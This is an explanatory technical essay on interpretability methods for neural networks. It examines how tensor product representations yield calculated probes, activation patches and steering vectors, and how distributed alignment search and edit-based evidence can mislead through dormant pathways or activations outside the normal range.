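If hidden states are TPRs, a researcher who has fitted the formula should be able to calculate a working probe without training one, or a working patch without copying one. Zhang and McCoy tested this on six-token sequences, which recurrent networks copied or reversed, and on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. For the sentences, they used three embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, and three language models, whose vectors they took from the final layer at the full stop.

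The formula explained 90% to 94% of the variance in the embedding models' vectors, but less in the language models' (64% in OLMo-2-13B, 71% in Qwen3-8B and 74% in GPT-OSS-20b). Zhang and McCoy suggest that this is because training doesn't optimise the full stop's vector to represent a sentence.

The simplest derivation concerns analogies, in which the same change of wording shifts the hidden state by the same vector. Changing the subject from "actor" to "linguist" leaves every other term of the formula as it was, so the shift is

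W((linguist − actor) ⊗ subject)

whatever the verb and object are. For ModernBERT, one of the embedding models, the shifts that this formula predicted had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 with the real ones. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way.) Zhang and McCoy then added predicted shifts to real sentence vectors and checked whether the nearest vector was that of the right sentence. The predicted shifts did as well as shifts taken from two other sentences, or better. The original sentence stayed among the candidates, to meet a criticism of earlier work on word analogies.

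A linear probe for the subject takes three steps: undo W, unbind the subject, and compare the result with every filler vector. Suppose that W changes nothing and b is zero. Unbinding the subject from [[4, 7], [7, 11]] gives (2, 1). The comparison is an inner product with each filler vector, scaled to length 1. This gives 2.24 for cats and 1.58 for dogs, so the probe answers "cats". All three steps are linear, so they collapse into one matrix of probe weights:

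weights = F(uᵀ ⊗ I)W⁺

Here the rows of F are the filler vectors, u is the unbinding vector, I is the identity matrix and W⁺ is an approximate inverse of W. Probes for different roles differ only in u.

The approximate inverse is the weak point. In the recurrent networks, W squeezes 4,096 products into 256 numbers, and no matrix can undo that exactly. Zhang and McCoy used a damped inverse and chose the amount of damping by checking it against hidden states with known contents. They offer no principled explanation of why this works, but the calculated probes come close to trained ones in most cases:

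| Vector | Probe for | Trained probe | Calculated probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | subject | 99.3% | 89.6% |
| ModernBERT | object | 96.5% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | subject | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | object | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Recurrent network (GRU), reversing | first token | 58.7% | 57.3% |
| Recurrent network (GRU), reversing | last token | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The GRU results show that a linear probe can miss information that the hidden state contains. The network reversed every test sequence correctly, so its hidden state must contain the first token, but a trained linear probe found it only 58.7% of the time. The network's decoder was right 99.96% of the time when given the fitted formula's vectors, so those vectors also contained the token.

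The same steps give the encoder of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). For the feature "cats as subject", the encoder unbinds the subject and takes the inner product with the vector for "cats" alone. Zhang and McCoy built 159 features, one for each word-role pair, and used the pseudoinverse (a generalised inverse) of the encoder as the decoder. These SAEs reconstructed the hidden states with an average R² of 0.96, slightly below SAEs trained in the usual way. They scored between 95% and nearly 100% on feature quality, which is the probability that a feature is more active on a sentence with its word-role pair than on one without it.

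The R² of 0.96 is weaker evidence for the formula than it seems. In OLMo, the formula explains 64% of the variance, but the SAE derived from it reconstructs 98%. The formula uses only the words and their roles, whereas the SAE reads the real hidden state and can give each feature any positive weight, so it can reproduce variation that the bindings don't predict. The derivation also doesn't make the features sparse. In the worked example, the unscaled inner product with (2, 1) is 5 for both dogs and cats, so "dogs as subject" would be just as active as "cats as subject".

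Activation patching is the last derivation. If two prompts differ only in their subject, the formula predicts one hidden state from the other:

h(linguist) = h(actor) + W((linguist − actor) ⊗ subject)

A researcher can then perform constituent surgery that changes a single filler by patching in the calculated vector, without running the model on the "linguist" prompt.

All these methods can be derived from one formula, so a TPR is sufficient to explain why they work, but atomic pair features could explain it too. Zhang and McCoy's vectors are long enough to reproduce any set of atomic pairs, since each of the 82 words gets 128 or 256 numbers and each of the three roles gets four. Their better evidence comes from withholding seven nouns as subjects and seven others as objects when fitting the embedding models. The average R² was 0.951 on sentences with withheld pairs and 0.973 on the others,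 a much smaller drop than atomic pairs should produce. A similar test on the recurrent networks gave a substitution accuracy of 0.94, but most of those sequences probably contained only one withheld pair, which a decoder can fill in by elimination.

### What the agreement with patching establishes

Zhang and McCoy compared calculated patches with ordinary ones at every layer and at 14 token positions, scoring each patch by how much of the other prompt's behaviour it restored. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.9998 in OLMo, 0.99991 in GPT-OSS and 0.99999 in Qwen3-8B.

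Part of this agreement comes from places where patching has no effect. OLMo-2-13B has 40 layers, giving 560 combinations of layer and token. The effect shifts from the subject to the last token, which suggests that about one token per layer carries it. If so, only around 40 of the 560 patches (7%) matter, and the two methods will easily agree on the rest. Correlation also doesn't measure scale, so it would still be perfect if every calculated patch had half the effect of the ordinary one.

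Another of their measures, the average absolute difference between the scores, rules out that possibility. It was 0.00098 in OLMo. Even if all of the difference came from 40 patches, their scores would differ by only about 0.014 on average, which is tiny if a fully effective patch scores about 1. The calculated patches therefore have almost the same effect as ordinary ones.

But this barely tests binding, because the two prompts share a fixed template and all their roles. At each layer and token, the formula only has to supply the difference between two nouns in the same role. A lookup table with one average vector per subject noun could do that, and so could atomic pair features. Swapping the subject and object, as in "the actor will see the student" and "the student will see the actor", would be a better test because both prompts contain the same words. McCoy and colleagues' edits that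 move a word to a new role come closer to such a test.

### What steering does to a tensor product code

Steering vectors usually come from averages, and for a TPR the averages can be worked out in advance. Take one vector that holds a whole sentence, and let X be a noun that occurs equally often as subject and object, with the same range of other nouns. Let m be the average vector of those other nouns. The averages are then:

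- X as subject: X ⊗ subject + m ⊗ object + verb
- X as object: m ⊗ subject + X ⊗ object + verb
- difference: (X − m) ⊗ (subject − object)

This follows from the formula, not from an experiment, so the steering vector for moving X into the subject role is specific to X. Averaging it over all the nouns to isolate the role gives zero, because the differences X − m cancel. No direction for "subject" therefore works for every noun. In the worked example, which has only two nouns, the vector for cats is [[−1, −1], [2, 2]] and the vector for dogs is [[1, 1], [−2, −2]].

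The cancellation happens in any code that adds up pair vectors, including atomic ones, as long as every noun appears equally often in both roles. It doesn't require multiplication, but multiplication does give the vectors for different nouns a common form.

Even for the right noun, the edit is imprecise. Adding the vector for cats to "dogs chase cats" moves "cats" into the subject role but leaves "dogs" there too, so the subject becomes dogs + cats − m. The object becomes m, an average noun. Doubling the vector makes "cats" outweigh "dogs" as the subject, but the object becomes 2m − cats, which matches no noun. Constituent surgery avoids this by explicitly removing "dogs" from the subject role, which requires knowing that "dogs" was there.

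If the researcher instead compares sentences that contain X in either role with sentences that don't, the difference is ½(X − m) ⊗ (subject + object). Adding this difference puts some of X into both roles, which is enough to change the topic of a text. McCoy and colleagues cite an analysis in which strengthening a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made a language model's output keep returning to the bridge. Such a result doesn't require binding, since a plain sum of concepts would also predict it.

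The formula rules out a shared role direction only where one vector holds both nouns. It is therefore consistent with Feng and Steinhardt's mean interventions, which used one difference vector to swap tags for every name. Those interventions edited tokens that each held a single item, so there was no second noun to cancel the difference.

Dawlah and colleagues' steering experiment, in which the effect didn't clearly depend on the noun's actual role, is harder to interpret. If the model reads the subject linearly, a TPR wouldn't predict this dependence, because the edit adds the same amount of X to the subject whatever X's role. A direction that only makes the noun a more likely answer would give the same result. Asking the model who was acted on could separate the two explanations, since the TPR vector should make X a less likely answer and the noun direction should make it a more likely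 one.

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts from the hypothesis that the network carries out a simple algorithm with named variables, such as "subject" and "object". If changing part of the network's activations always has the same effect as changing the matching variable, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, describe the method with an invertible matrix A that re-expresses the hidden state in new coordinates, so that each variable has its own block. A second matrix, D, keeps the block for one variable and sets the rest to zero. To give the target sentence the variable's value from a source sentence, DAS computes

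ĥ = A⁻¹((I − D)A h_target + D A h_source)

and lets the network continue from ĥ. Gradient descent adjusts A, with the network frozen, until the network gives the answers that the algorithm would give after the same change.

For a TPR, A can be the operation that unbinds all the roles. If the target is "cats chase dogs" and the source is "birds chase dogs", with birds = (5, 5), unbinding turns the target's table into [[2, 1], [1, 3]], whose columns are the subject and object. DAS replaces the first column with (5, 5), giving [[5, 1], [5, 3]], and A⁻¹ turns this back into a TPR, [[7, 13], [11, 19]]. Surgery produces the same TPR by subtracting cats ⊗ subject and adding birds ⊗ subject.

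DAS is trained to find a subspace that produces the right answers when swapped. DISCOVER, the method behind constituent surgery, fits the formula to the hidden states and never trains on the outcome of an edit, so a successful edit is a separate test of the hypothesis. DAS copies the new content from another run, so it can move a filler that no one has listed, but it doesn't specify how "cats" as subject relates to "cats" as object. It therefore provides evidence of localisation by subspace (sense (c)) without identifying the code inside the subspace.

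### Information that the network doesn't use

A probe can succeed by learning the task itself, regardless of how the network works. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. Each word gets an arbitrary label, such as 1 for "cats" and 0 for "dogs", and a new probe learns to predict the labels. Nothing in the network's training could have encouraged it to represent these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which label belongs to each word. The gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task indicates how much of the original probe's success comes from the representation.

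For binding, it also helps to test the probe on new nouns, as the fall in accuracy in Dawlah and colleagues' tests showed.

A probe can also succeed when the information is present but plays no part in the output. Control tasks don't rule this out, because an unused binding can be as easy to read as a used one. McCoy and colleagues add that the information a probe extracts might be only a small part of the representation. DISCOVER tries to reconstruct the whole hidden state instead, but a close reconstruction can also include information that the network doesn't use. Editing the binding answers the objection, because if the network's answer follows the new binding, something in the edited vector affects the output.

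In constituent surgery, testing the formula on pairs withheld from the fit serves much the same purpose as a control task, because it shows whether the formula has only memorised pairs.

### Edits that act through dormant pathways

An edit can change the answer without touching the representation that the network normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how this can happen when a researcher patches a single direction. Suppose that an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 when the subject is "cats" and −1 when it is "dogs", but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0, but later layers would answer "cats" if it were positive. The states are then:

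- cats: (1, 0)
- dogs: (−1, 0)

Replacing the whole "dogs" vector with the "cats" vector has no effect, since only the ignored coordinate changes. The two states differ by √2 along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, so patching along that direction instead adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1) to the "dogs" state, which gives (0, 1). The second coordinate is now positive, so the network answers "cats". This edit worked by activating a dormant direction, even though it makes the diagonal look like the place where the network stores the subject.

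DAS searches for directions that change the answer, so it can find a direction that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues give an example from a task in which a language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. DAS found a direction in a feed-forward layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They argue that many feed-forward layers contain such directions, because the matrix that maps a layer's hidden units to its output discards much of their activity.

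They also connect this to fact editing, which changes a model's weights so that it answers a factual question differently. Earlier researchers had found that such edits work whether or not the edited weights store the fact, and a dormant pathway would explain why. A successful edit in one place is therefore not enough to show that the information is localised there.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They also attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the subspaces. The two groups disagree about what should count as an illusion and how common illusions are, but the arithmetic above holds either way. Makelov and colleagues don't reject subspace patching. In the same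 task, they used DAS to find a direction that did carry the position information, and confirmed it with further experiments on the mechanism. They consider patches to the residual stream less prone to the problem.

Constituent surgery largely avoids this problem because DISCOVER doesn't choose its vectors for their effect on the answer. In the example, the second coordinate never varies, so a good fit would assign it zero. The fitted difference between cats and dogs would be (2, 0), and adding it to the "dogs" state would give (1, 0), which correctly has no effect. This protection depends on the quality of the fit, because small errors in directions where the hidden states barely vary add little to the squared error, but a later layer might be sensitive to them.

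### Edits that leave the normal range

Edits may create activations that the network never produces by itself, and its response to them may then reveal little about its usual behaviour. Grant and colleagues show that swapping single coordinates between hidden states will eventually cause this for almost any arrangement of those states. If the states fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin, both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are normal, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. The only exceptions are boxes whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes. The problem is therefore especially relevant to tests of localisation by neuron (sense (a)).

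Grant and colleagues also measured how far edited states depart from normal ones in practice for three methods: mean interventions in a replication of Feng and Steinhardt's work, reconstructions by an SAE, and a version of DAS. In all three, the edited states were further from the normal states than two sets of normal states were from each other. The researchers stress that this doesn't make the conclusions of those studies wrong. Some departures are harmless, for instance if they lie in directions that don't affect later layers.

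Grant and colleagues built a small network that shows how a departure from normal activations can matter. Class A has the states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now answers A, as intended. But the answer comes entirely from a unit that adds the first two coordinates and subtracts the other two. That unit is inactive for all four normal states, so the edit works through a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use. In an extended version of the network, the same edit gives the expected answer in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing edits across contexts and reporting how far they move the activations.

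One attempt to keep DAS edits closer to normal states added a penalty for edited states that were far from the average of normal states with the same variable values. With a small penalty, the edits stayed closer to normal and were just as accurate. In synthetic tests, alignments whose edits stayed closer to normal during training also transferred better to new classes.

This objection does apply to constituent surgery. Write each hidden state as the formula's vector plus a remainder, e, which the formula doesn't capture. After an edit from "cats chase dogs" to "dogs chase cats", the network receives

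TPR(dogs chase cats) + e(cats chase dogs)

whereas the real vector for "dogs chase cats" contains its own remainder. The edit is exact only if the two remainders are equal. In Zhang and McCoy's fits to language models, the remainder holds 26% to 36% of the variance. Sentences with the same words may share much of it, but any part that depends on who chases whom will still reflect the old sentence. The edited vector could look normal in size and direction and still combine two parts that never occur together.

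Steering is more likely to push activations outside their normal range, because researchers often increase the strength of the vector until the behaviour changes. Grant and colleagues cite experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15. Patching a whole vector inserts a state that the model normally produces, although that state may not fit with the unpatched tokens around it.

### Alignments that can fit anything

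DAS is uninformative if the map A is flexible enough to find any algorithm in any network. Grant and colleagues cite a 2025 argument by Sutter and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, a powerful enough nonlinear map can align any causal abstraction with a neural network. Intuitively, if every input has its own hidden state, a flexible map can sort those states into whatever variables the researcher proposes, as a lookup table could. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the map performs. This is a reason to be cautious about the nonlinear methods that improved scores on the MIB benchmark.

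The usual reply is to restrict the map to a linear one, which can rotate and stretch the space but can't rearrange individual states arbitrarily. Constituent surgery also uses a linear map, W, and DISCOVER fits it to the hidden states without using the answers, so W can't be tuned to make the edits succeed.

The method's flexibility comes from the roles, because nothing limits how much computation the researcher's parser performs in assigning them. If every word's role included the correct answer to the question, the roles would supply what the network was supposed to work out, and an edit that changed the role would also supply the new answer. McCoy and colleagues' roles describe positions rather than answers. Their comparison with word-order roles is a partial safeguard because it shows how much accuracy depends on the more elaborate parser.
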